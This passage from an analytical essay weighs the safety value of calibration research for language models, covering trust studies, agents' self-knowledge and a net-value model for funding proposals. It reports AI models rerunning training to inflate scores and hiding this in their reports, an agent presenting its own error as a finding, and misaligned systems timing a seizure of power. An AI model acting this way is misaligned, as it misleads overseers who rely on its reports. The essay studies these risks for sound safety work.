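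A good record can also make a later falsehood more persuasive. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 participants had four conversations with an advisor that was always right, then a fifth in which it argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved about 46 points towards the false answer, roughly as far as helpful advisors moved people overall. The group was small, and the last conversation was about the question each participant had felt least sure of. Still, the same pattern would be dangerous if a model behaved well for months and then deceived someone about something important.

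Hardly any research follows users for longer than one sitting. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time even though they knew its flaws. Familiarity alone may therefore raise trust, so it is hard to tell from most users' behaviour whether better confidence scores contributed. No published experiment appears to hold a model's accuracy fixed, improve its calibration and then track for months how much work people give it.

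### The argument that calibration speeds up AI development

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that more delegation is the main effect, and a harmful one. They compare safety work on current models to a charity that worries about dangerous self-driving cars and pays researchers to make today's self-driving cars safer. The research would be valuable, but it would also lead people to buy self-driving cars sooner. If the charity mainly feared later, more powerful vehicles, its funding would have hastened their arrival.

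Applied to calibration, the argument is that better calibration makes people trust a model more, so they use it more, which brings in revenue that pays for research into more capable models. This would apply even to temperature scaling, which adds nothing to a model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, is a precedent for safety research leading to commercial adoption. It began as an alignment technique and, according to the post *On closed-door AI safety research*, made chatbots possible and led to profits and more capabilities research, although people still debate its overall effect. The post also says that companies can sell safety and reliability to corporate customers. But this precedent casts doubt on the idea that calibration in particular drives adoption, because chatbots sold extremely well even though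 training on human preferences tends to make models worse calibrated, as the Apple experiments found.

The evidence for the first link, from calibration to trust, is poor. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, though with simple classifiers instead of language models. In the study, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and another 175 acted as loan officers. Calibrating the models cut calibration error from 9 points to 1 for rain and from 6 to 1 for loans, but people's trust did not noticeably change, and their decisions followed the predictions about as closely as without calibration. The errors were small to begin with and each version had only 30 to 35 users, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

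Nizri and colleagues brought people's decisions closer to the calibrated predictions by deliberately exaggerating the probabilities they reported. People tend to treat a high probability as lower than it is, so a true 80% might be reported as 90% to compensate. A company that wants customers to act on its model's advice may therefore have a commercial reason to overstate confidence, contrary to the assumption that calibration helps sales.

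People can also keep relying on a language model that they trust less or not at all. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence behind each claim lowered researchers' trust in a language model but did not measurably change how much they relied on it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One woman kept using her chatbot after it repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a financial figure said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Both felt that the help outweighed the errors. However, the sample included only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had stopped using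 chatbots because of errors.

Errors reduce what people will pay for an AI tool, but less than one might expect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

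| Failures seen | Expected payout at that failure rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The difference in the tool's accuracy lowered the expected payout by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6. Changing calibration alone would not change the failure rate, so it might affect bids even less, unless it helped people choose the tasks on which the tool would succeed.

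Surveys of companies give the adoption argument some support. *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% of small-business owners had met barriers to investing in AI, with lack of trust among the main ones. But lack of trust in such a survey can mean worry about leaked data or legal liability as well as invented facts, and calibration helps only with invented facts. Data security is a common obstacle. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 850 executives, conducted for Denodo, in which 67% of organisations struggled with security and access controls for AI data. Denodo sells data-management products, so it has an interest in that result.

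Firms also buy systems they distrust. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another survey in which companies kept spending heavily on AI despite doubts about it. Comparing models' sales with their hallucination rates would provide the most direct evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. GPT-5.5 led a major ranking in spring 2026 despite a very high hallucination rate, but a high ranking does not show that a model sold well.

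The later links look stronger, though some doubt remains. More use raises revenue when customers pay for usage, but much less when they pay a flat subscription. A better-calibrated model may also take its new customers from a rival, which raises one company's revenue but not the industry's. As for the last link, AI companies clearly spend revenue on building stronger models. But they also raise money from investors on the promise of future revenue, so a small change in this year's sales may not change their research budgets much.

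### Replies to the adoption argument

Poor calibration is probably not what limits the adoption of language models. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, when the leading models were still badly overconfident.

Unreliable confidence is a bigger problem for AI agents that act without review than for chatbots. A person can dismiss an invented figure in a conversation, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds has to know how often it will be wrong. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Unreliable confidence could be one reason the other organisations are not scaling agents. If so, calibration research would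 speed up the kind of delegation that safety researchers worry about most. However, the growth at large companies suggests that many are scaling agents without waiting for better calibration.

Defenders of calibration can also argue that trust is good when it matches a system's real reliability. The worker in the first example who triples her use acts on 15 errors instead of 14, but she also gets 240 right answers instead of 80. If she would have made more than one mistake doing the additional 200 tasks herself, she is better off. However, her trust may spread from tasks the model does reliably to tasks it doesn't. People do distinguish between tasks to some extent. In the 2023 study of trust over time, users who saw a system fail on one type of question trusted it less on that type. They could do so because they saw the failures, which they would not see on questions that nobody can check.

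Misplaced trust may be the larger danger. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants answered 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong correctly when they worked without it, but only 33% when they saw its answers with no expression of doubt. People already follow confident systems into error. Refusing to fund calibration research would not change that, and it would leave people with worse information about when to distrust those systems.

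The adoption argument is also in tension with the claim that companies would do the work anyway. If they would have made an improvement just as soon without a grant, the grant caused neither the better calibration nor the extra revenue. A funder can reject a calibration project because industry will do the work or because the project will speed industry up, but the more likely industry is to do the work just as soon by itself, the less likely the project is to speed it up.

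On present evidence, faster adoption is a weak reason to reject a calibration project, but a better reason not to count users' increased trust as a benefit. A safety project should show that people act on fewer wrong answers, even after they get used to the system.

### A study of the weakest link

The least supported step in the argument is the first, that better calibration increases trust, and therefore use, when accuracy stays the same. To test it, a company with a large product would need to give customers the same model with the same answers and randomly vary only the confidence they see: none, the model's original confidence, or an improved version. The company would then follow them for at least six months, because trust seems to rise with familiarity whatever the system does, and only a comparison between the groups can remove that effect.

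The study would mainly measure how many tasks people delegated, what share they checked, how many errors they acted on and whether they renewed. It should record what people do as well as what they report, since some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything and then accepted summaries uncritically. The researchers would also need to mix tasks with known answers into the ordinary work, to count the errors that nobody noticed.

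The commercial effect may be small, so detecting it would take a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in renewals from 80% to 82%, a study would need about 6,000 customers in each group. Changes in how often users check answers should be detectable with far fewer, so an outside team could study them in a few companies. The concern about trust would be much weaker if people given the improved confidence scores delegated more but acted on fewer errors in total. If they acted on more errors, they would be worse protected even though the calibration method had worked.

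## Overconfidence and self-knowledge in powerful AI agents

An AI agent's mistakes could do far more damage in some kinds of work than in ordinary office tasks. AI companies are trying to build automated AI researchers, for example, and one that misjudged its own work might persuade its developers that an unsafe system was safe. Better self-knowledge would make that mistake less likely, but it would also be useful to an agent with harmful goals, so its overall effect on risk isn't obvious.

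### A well-meaning system that misjudges a danger

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Hua calls overconfidence in early transformative AI a neglected, tractable and existential problem. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The post dates from July 2025 or later, since its comments mention xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler that month.

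Hua worries that a system with no bad intentions might build a superintelligence or another dangerous technology, or design new institutions, because it wrongly believes they are safe. Suppose such a system approves ten successors, one after another, and is 99% confident each time that the new one is safe. If that confidence is accurate, there is a 90% chance that all ten are safe. If the true probability is 90% each time, the chance is only 35%.

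Researchers who look inside a model for signs of deception might find nothing wrong with one that doesn't know it is overconfident. Hua also thinks that training more naturally produces overconfidence than scheming against developers. One commenter suggested that overconfidence might arise because reinforcement learning often rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones, which could teach a model that whatever it does is right.

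Companies already work on the overconfidence that customers notice, so the claim that the problem is neglected holds up better for judgments customers can't check, such as whether a successor system is safe. Tractability is more doubtful. Hua reasons that pretraining already calibrates a model's predictions of the next word, so researchers only have to bring out that calibration more generally. Apple's experiments support the premise for short answers, but they also show that reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which agents depend on, tend to destroy this calibration.

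Readers of the post were divided. Hua noted in an edit that it had 20 agree/disagree votes, with a net score of −2. In a later edit, he offered a narrower claim that is easier to defend: people will probably use early transformative AI to build superintelligence, and the result could be disastrous if that AI doesn't realise it can't do so safely.

### Whether capable systems would correct themselves

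A commenter, JG, replied that any system intelligent enough to threaten the whole world would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and correct it. JG argued that a system of roughly human ability could destroy the world only by building a superintelligence, which requires a lot of learning from mistakes. JG also argued that the correction is easy, because the system only has to lower all its confidence estimates.

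Another commenter, FS, answered that highly capable agents can remain poorly calibrated, just as the most successful people are often not the best calibrated. FS expected the first dangerous agents to notice their overconfidence, but thought they might be unable to fix it without losing more in other abilities than they gained. FS gave perhaps a 30% chance that these agents will be much worse than people at learning from mistakes. JG thought the example of successful people mostly reflects selection, presumably because people hear about overconfident gamblers who won but not those who lost.

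The evidence so far favours JG on whether fixing overconfidence damages other abilities. In the experiments with calibration rewards described earlier, accuracy fell by just under one percentage point on average. Those experiments used small models answering short questions, so the result may not hold for long projects. JG's remedy is also incomplete. Lowering every estimate would make the agent act less often, but it wouldn't improve discrimination, so the agent would be no better at telling a safe plan from a dangerous one.

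The two sides were closer than they first appeared. JG meant overconfidence in general, and accepted that a capable system might predict poorly in fields with little data. Superintelligence safety is such a field, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Hua suggested that a model might be well calibrated on tasks that are easy to check and overconfident on the rest. JG found this possible but odd, since a good researcher has to generalise from little data. Testers could investigate this by giving an agent feedback on only some kinds of work and comparing its calibration on those with its calibration on the rest.

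They also disagreed about which systems matter. JG thought fixing a flaw in the first dangerous system was not worth the effort, because others with different flaws would soon follow. A commenter called Buck agreed that systems capable of taking over could probably handle their own overconfidence, but pointed out that earlier, weaker systems may shape the world in which the more capable ones appear. Buck also acknowledged that ordinary capability research might solve the problem first, though he didn't consider this objection decisive. Experiments on current models can't settle this part of the dispute, which is about strategy.

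### Agents that predict their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how well AI agents know their own abilities. The study asked models to predict their success before attempting a task, which is when an agent has to decide whether to act.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task while estimating its chances. All the models overestimated their success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

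Newer and larger models generally did no better. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in overconfidence or discrimination as general capability rose. Among Claude models, however, each more capable model was less overconfident than the last. Their discrimination also seemed to improve, but it started low, and most of them still had worse discrimination than several Llama and GPT models. Like the study of limited metacognition discussed earlier, these results suggest that differences between companies' training methods matter as well as capability.

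The second experiment made failure costly. Each model received a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. If its chance of success is p, accepting is worth:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

A model that wants to maximise its expected profit should therefore accept whenever p is above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them. Let h be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones. Then:

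expected profit per contract = (h − f) / 2

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines every contract. A model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results, so it could learn from failure. The researchers ran 512 of these series of contracts.

GPT-4.1 remained about as overconfident as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its contracts, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

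The successful models gained mostly by becoming more cautious, as they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could fulfil. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, for an average profit of 4 cents. If it becomes more selective without getting better at telling the two apart, it might accept 65% and 35%, for a profit of 15 cents. To get much closer to 50 cents, it would need to distinguish them more accurately.

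Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions roughly made sense given their own estimates, after allowing for risk aversion. Poor decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. The models acted on their stated confidence, which also suggests that it was sincere.

These results partly support both sides of the Hua thread. Several models changed their behaviour after a few failures, as JG would expect. But every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after failing about half the time, and some hardly adjusted. The setting also made learning unusually easy, because the models found out immediately whether each attempt had succeeded.

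The third experiment removed that advantage. Ten models (counting different reasoning settings separately) worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, such as running code or opening files. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. For most models, these estimates didn't improve as the model became familiar with the problem, though the researchers had expected them to.

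All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after the final answer than after the first step. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose gradually on problems they would fail, and in the later steps their discrimination fell below its starting level. Several recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

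This pattern is a problem for supervisors because an agent's doubts may be least informative late in a long task, when it is about to deliver the result. Having the agent reflect after delivery is an easy partial remedy, at least for the models that benefited from it.

All the models in the study are at least a year old, and the strongest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether people would have done better. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues on trivia and drawings, in which models discriminated about as well as people or better.

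### Research agents that misjudge their own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested AI models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that the organisation applies to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

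This is a small, harmless case of what Hua fears. The agent mistook an error in its own work for a fact about the world, so a reader who trusted its report would have believed something false. A similar mistake in a safety evaluation could make a dangerous model look weak.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other newer models, found that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. Asking an agent to compare its work with an alternative isn't a dependable way to expose its mistakes, because models can be biased towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

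Better self-knowledge wouldn't correct every misleading report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper neither model had seen. After adjustment for training time, the better model achieved 15% of that improvement.

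When they failed to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky score would make a useless method look better. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points without any real improvement. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

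Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. To the extent that the models knew what they were doing, the problem was their reporting rather than their self-knowledge. A calibration project could help with GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment, but fixing the behavior in the repeated runs would require honesty training or independent checks.

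### The case for reducing plausible but wrong research

The alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a broader argument for this kind of work in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*. He starts from John Wentworth's view that an AI catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", meaning work that looks good but is wrong, rather than from scheming. In Wentworth's scenario, an AI gives a company a supposed solution to the alignment problem, and the company goes ahead with self-improving AI before anyone realises that the solution doesn't work. Demski finds this plausible and concludes that people who want more capable AI and people who want safer AI share an interest in reducing slop.

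Suppose an AI produces 100 research ideas, of which 10 are sound, and confidently recommends those 10 along with 30 bad ones.

| | 30 bad ideas recommended | 5 bad ideas recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Capability team, which can test every recommended idea | 40 tests to find 10 sound ideas | 15 tests to find 10 sound ideas |
| Alignment team, which cannot test and picks one | 25% chance of a sound idea | 67% chance of a sound idea |

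The capability team saves time and money, while the alignment team becomes much less likely to rely on a false solution. The improvement therefore seems to matter more where testing is impossible. One commenter similarly argued that sloppy AI can speed up capability work much more easily than it can produce good alignment ideas.

The main objection is that reducing slop is ordinary capability work. In the discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions*, a commenter took Demski's claim that anti-slop AI helps everyone make fewer mistakes and replaced "anti-slop AI" with "more powerful AI (if aligned)". The claim seemed to work just as well. The commenter added that a model that contains the right answer but gives people a flattering wrong one is in effect a mediocre model. Another commenter worried that everything would move faster, leaving alignment as far behind as before and everyone with less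 time to react.

The objection is right about methods that reduce slop by improving a model's ideas, but it is weaker against methods that only make the model doubt its bad ideas. In the example, the AI has the same 10 sound ideas throughout, but the capability team still speeds up because it needs 25 fewer tests. Researchers who want credit for differential progress should therefore measure their method's benefit on work that people can't readily test, where ordinary research has less to gain. To do this, they need some way to grade that work, such as experts who already know where the flaws are.

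### From forecasting questions to one's own work

Hua's preferred remedy is to train AI systems to seek the truth as a scientist does, with forecasting questions as a benchmark. These questions have an advantage over exam questions because nobody knows the answers when the model responds, but the answers eventually become known. Hua doubts that there is enough data to train on forecasting questions, and also doubts that a good forecaster would be well calibrated about its own work.

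A commenter replied that suitable data are plentiful. A model could forecast how a patient's illness will develop, how official statistics will change or whether a clinical trial will succeed. It could also predict whether a code change will make a test fail, or what will follow from any decision it makes. That largely answers the first doubt, but Hua still worried about the second, that training on forecasts would teach a kind of calibration that doesn't carry over.

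Reward-trained models are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, which gives some reason for that worry. Judging one's own work may also be harder than making most other judgments. A forecaster who misjudges next year's unemployment rate usually lacked information, but an agent that misjudges its own experiment may have had all the information it needed and overlooked a mistake. It may then overlook the mistake again for the same reason when it reviews the result.

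Some transfer is still plausible. Good forecasters ask how often similar things have happened before. An agent with that habit might estimate how often a surprising result in a pilot experiment comes from a fault in the setup, as GPT-6 Astra needed to do. Forecasts about code or the agent's own decisions are also closer to the judgments at issue than forecasts of economic statistics, so they seem a better place to start.

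A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on forecasts and another on the same number of ordinary questions, then have each rate its confidence in research it had produced. Experts would grade the research without seeing those ratings. Even with 400 graded pieces per model, half of them sound, the forecast-trained model's AUROC would have to be about 0.08 higher for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a smaller gain would require more expert grading, which is expensive.

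### When better self-knowledge raises the risk

Barkan and colleagues point out that accurate self-assessment would also help a misaligned system, or a person misusing one. Several ways AI could cause serious harm involve actions where failure has significant consequences. They think poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from some of these, but calibration could improve quickly in future models.

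In a related reply to Hua, a commenter expected the first misaligned systems to overestimate their chances and fail partway through an attempt to seize power, which would alert people to the danger. Better calibration could remove that warning.

| | Overconfident system | Well-calibrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Means well | May approve something dangerous | More likely to stop or ask for help |
| Has harmful goals | More likely to fail early and reveal itself | More likely to wait until it can succeed |

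Let m be the chance that a system has harmful goals. Let B be the amount by which better self-knowledge would reduce the risk of catastrophe if the system means well, and H the amount by which it would increase the risk if it doesn't. The overall change in risk is:

m × H − (1 − m) × B

Better self-knowledge therefore does more good than harm when B/H is greater than m/(1 − m). If m is 10%, the benefit B only has to be more than a ninth of the harm H, but if m is 50%, B has to be greater than H. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and researchers disagree widely about m, so two people could accept all the experiments described here and still reach opposite conclusions.

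Hua mostly didn't expect the early systems he had in mind to be misaligned, which explains much of his position. He was also suspicious of any argument for allowing small disasters for the sake of a greater good. As a safer source of warnings, he suggested that researchers remove one part of a model's training at a time and see whether its behaviour becomes alarming. Another commenter agreed that nobody should cause failures on purpose or hold back a concrete measure that would save lives, but saw no duty to spend years founding a research field that one expects to do more harm than good. Whether early failures would happen and whether people would respond to them are empirical questions, but how much weight to give them is partly an ethical question.

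Benefit B also depends on what developers do with a cautious answer. Hua hopes that a well-calibrated AI would tell its developers it needed more time to solve alignment, and help arrange a slowdown. A commenter feared that a company would find this unacceptable and retrain the system until it agreed to go ahead. In that case, the calibration work would have achieved nothing, and the retraining might have taught the system to be overconfident.

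Some projects can avoid part of the trade-off by giving the better estimates only to the agent's overseers. A separate model that predicts an agent's errors, or an independent estimator of harm like the one Bengio proposes, could help people decide when to intervene without improving the agent's judgement of when to act. The separation is imperfect because an agent may learn from how often people stop it, and a company may later use the same estimates to train the agent. Still, a safety funder has good reason to prefer this design for agents whose goals are uncertain. Training the agent to know its own limits makes more sense when there is strong evidence that its goals are good, or when its work is too limited for it to do serious harm even if it were hostile.

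## Working three research proposals through the tests

Few proposals pass every test or fail every one. A project might help overseers a great deal but overlap with work that companies are already doing, or be original but of little use to anyone. A simple model shows how these results combine:

net value = a × (s − h) − o

Here a is the project's additionality, as a share between 0 and 1. The term s is how much the project's result would reduce risk if people used it, and h is how much risk it would add by making AI systems more capable or speeding up their adoption. Both are averages over the ways the project might turn out. The value of the best other use of the same effort is o. It is the unit for s and h, so it always equals 1, and a project with s = 4 could reduce risk by four times as much as that alternative would.

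All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

One way to estimate *a* is to ask how long other people would take to get the same result. Suppose a result stays useful for five years. If a company would have reached it six months later, the project adds six months of use out of five years, so *a* is 0.1. If there is a 50% chance that someone would reach it a year later and a 50% chance that nobody would reach it within the five years, *a* is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

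In the model, s and h are amounts because most safety research has some of each. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post for people worried about AI risk, makes this point about training on human feedback, which is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique. People have long argued over which it is, but the useful question is how much it speeds up AI relative to the safety it adds.

### How the two main objections weaken each other

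The model quantifies the tension between the objection that industry would do the work anyway and the objection that the work speeds up AI. Because a multiplies both s and h, the more someone believes the first objection, the less the second one matters. Suppose a defender and a critic of a project agree that s is 2, but the defender puts h at 1 and the critic puts it at 4.

| Additionality (a) | Net value, defender (h = 1) | Net value, critic (h = 4) |
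|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the project is fully additional (a = 1), their estimates are 3 apart. If a is 0.1, they are 0.3 apart, and most of the loss on either estimate is the researcher's time, which could have gone into something better. Two people who agree that industry is already handling the problem therefore have little reason to argue about whether calibration speeds up dangerous AI.

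The same logic applies to supporters. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, criticises people who want to speed up the AI skills that safety research needs. Some of them call this work very tractable and neglected by AI companies, but when asked whether it might also speed up AI in general, they reply that companies have already found all the easy improvements. The post argues that these claims are hard to reconcile if the skills overlap. An applicant who claims a high *a* for the benefits should likewise accept a high *a* for the harms, or explain the difference. One good explanation might be that a company would develop better confidence scores for its customers anyway but never give them to an independent overseer, which would make the safety benefit more additional than the harm.

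A crowded field is also not enough reason to set *a* near zero. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 post, counts about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a large machine-learning conference, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that output. The post's guess for the effective number is only about ten, because most robustness research isn't aimed at very powerful AI. Designing a calibration project with such systems in mind therefore raises *a*, but it also raises *h*, because research that matters more to powerful AI can also do more to bring it about.

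### Proposal A: better-calibrated answers in a chatbot

Suppose a team wants to train a chatbot to state its confidence more accurately when it answers factual questions.

This proposal gets a low a of 0.1 on the additionality test because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do the work. Delaney and colleagues also expected honesty research to pay for itself to some extent, since fewer false outputs could open new markets for AI.

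The tests of honesty and reliance give s = 2. People make fewer mistakes when a model expresses doubt about answers that deserve it, but calibration on trivia does little to expose a deceptive model. The tests of method and adoption give h = 1, because a developer can use better confidence scores to pick better answers, and users may delegate more.

net value = 0.1 × (2 − 1) − 1 = −0.9

The project itself does slightly more good than harm, but the same effort could have achieved about ten times as much elsewhere. Better evidence about industry's plans wouldn't make it worthwhile, because even if *a* were 1, it would only break even.

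### Proposal B: calibrated reports on work that people cannot fully check

A second team wants AI agents to report accurately how likely their work is to be sound. The proposal covers work that people can't fully check, such as a long research analysis or an argument that a new model is safe.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high. This shows a clear need for the method and, together with the oversight test, supports an s of 4, provided the method improves discrimination as well as calibration.

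Additionality is harder to judge because companies already do this work in settings where outcomes can be checked. At the business-software company SAP, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to predict at each step whether its current attempt would succeed (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). On simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The method needs an environment that shows whether each attempt succeeded, and proposal B lacks one.

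Other researchers are getting closer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates an agent's chance of success from the full record of its steps, and that works on new kinds of tasks without retraining. But training such a model is expensive, because each example requires running an agent and having people judge the result. Examples that only experts can grade cost even more, and a company has less reason to pay for them if customers can't see the improvement. Setting a to 0.6 allows for a 50% chance that somebody else does it within about a year.

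Most of h comes from the test on powerful agents. *differential acceleration* warns that many of the same weaknesses, including unreliability on tasks with no known right answer, hold back both AI research and safety research. Agents that could tell when their research was wrong would be useful for building stronger AI, and an agent with harmful goals could use the same self-knowledge to decide when to act on them. The team can keep h near 1 by giving the estimates to overseers and not training the agent on them.

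net value = 0.6 × (4 − 1) − 1 = +0.8

### Proposal C: measuring calibration on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

The third team would build tests rather than improve a model. The tests would measure whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and when someone deliberately tries to mislead it.

Commercial tests mostly skip such cases, which is a reason to set a high. However, Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep robustness research private to avoid helping attackers, so there is probably more of it than the number of published papers suggests. They also note that companies have an incentive to write tests their own models will pass, which is a reason to fund outside tests no matter how much companies test. An a of 0.5 is a compromise between these points.

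A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, so s is 2.5, lower than for proposal B. The measurement and oversight tests both support a figure of about this size, because corrections that work on one kind of task often fail on another, and supervisors need to know when that happens. A test adds almost nothing to a model's abilities, so h is only 0.2. It is above zero because developers can train against a published test and attackers can learn from it.

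net value = 0.5 × (2.5 − 0.2) − 1 = +0.15

The design of the test could easily eliminate that small margin. Ren and colleagues found that image classifiers' scores on a fixed collection of difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with general capability, while their scores against an attack that alters images to fool them had a correlation of −41.8%. Scores on fixed collections of adversarial text also correlated with general capability, though Ren and colleagues suggest that some of these collections measured something distinct when models were weaker. If the team writes a fixed list of misleading prompts, models may solve it within a few releases through ordinary progress. Attacks that adapt to each new model would work better, but they take more resources to build.

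### How far the inputs can move

| Proposal | a | s | h | o | Net value | Breaks even at s = | Breaks even at a = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot answers | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| B: agents' reports | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.8 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| C: difficult tests | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.15 | 2.2 | 0.43 |

Each break-even figure assumes that only one input changes. A project breaks even when s = h + o/a, which for proposal B is 1 + 1/0.6, or about 2.7. B therefore becomes a poor use of effort if its safety benefit is more than a third smaller than assumed. Smaller shortfalls in both a and s would also be enough. With a at 0.4 and s at 3, B's value is −0.2.

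The result for C is so close to zero that it is inconclusive. If the best alternative were worth 1.2 instead of 1, C's value would be −0.05. Only the result for A is robust, because s would have to be more than five times as large for A's value to change sign.

Proposal C also shows why the ratio of safety benefit to added risk isn't enough for a funding decision. The ratio is 12.5 for C and 4 for B, so a funder who ranked projects by it would put C first, although B does more good for the same effort.

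### Common errors in judging proposals

A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a calibration project has safety value, though some people treat it as proof. If a project improved an uncorrelated score that nobody used, its s would be zero and its net value would be −1, even if it did no harm.

Funders can also count a result twice, by crediting a grant with something a company already has. Searching the literature won't always prevent this. Delaney and colleagues note that companies leave safety research unpublished for commercial and security reasons, and sometimes because nobody wants to write the paper. Repeating private work can still be useful because publishing it makes it available to everyone else, but the grant should then get credit only for that wider access.

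Ignoring opportunity cost is perhaps the easiest mistake, because each proposal looks good on its own. Without o, the three proposals score +0.1, +1.8 and +1.15, so a funder would approve all of them.

Finally, a lab's safety label doesn't determine whether its work is safety research. Ren and colleagues use "safety by association" for the assumption that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is relevant to safety, even if it would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper under other authors' names. They add that researchers have an incentive to present capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. Work without a safety label can also be relevant to safety. Hathidara's study came from a business-software company, but it bears more directly on the oversight of agents than much of the work on chatbot hallucinations does.

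### What a proposal should supply, and when to stop

A good proposal gives evidence for each input. For a, the team should name the closest existing work, ask people at AI companies whether they have done or plan to do the same work, and estimate how long the result would take without the project. For s, the team should plan to compare the new confidence scores with random checks, as the oversight test requires.

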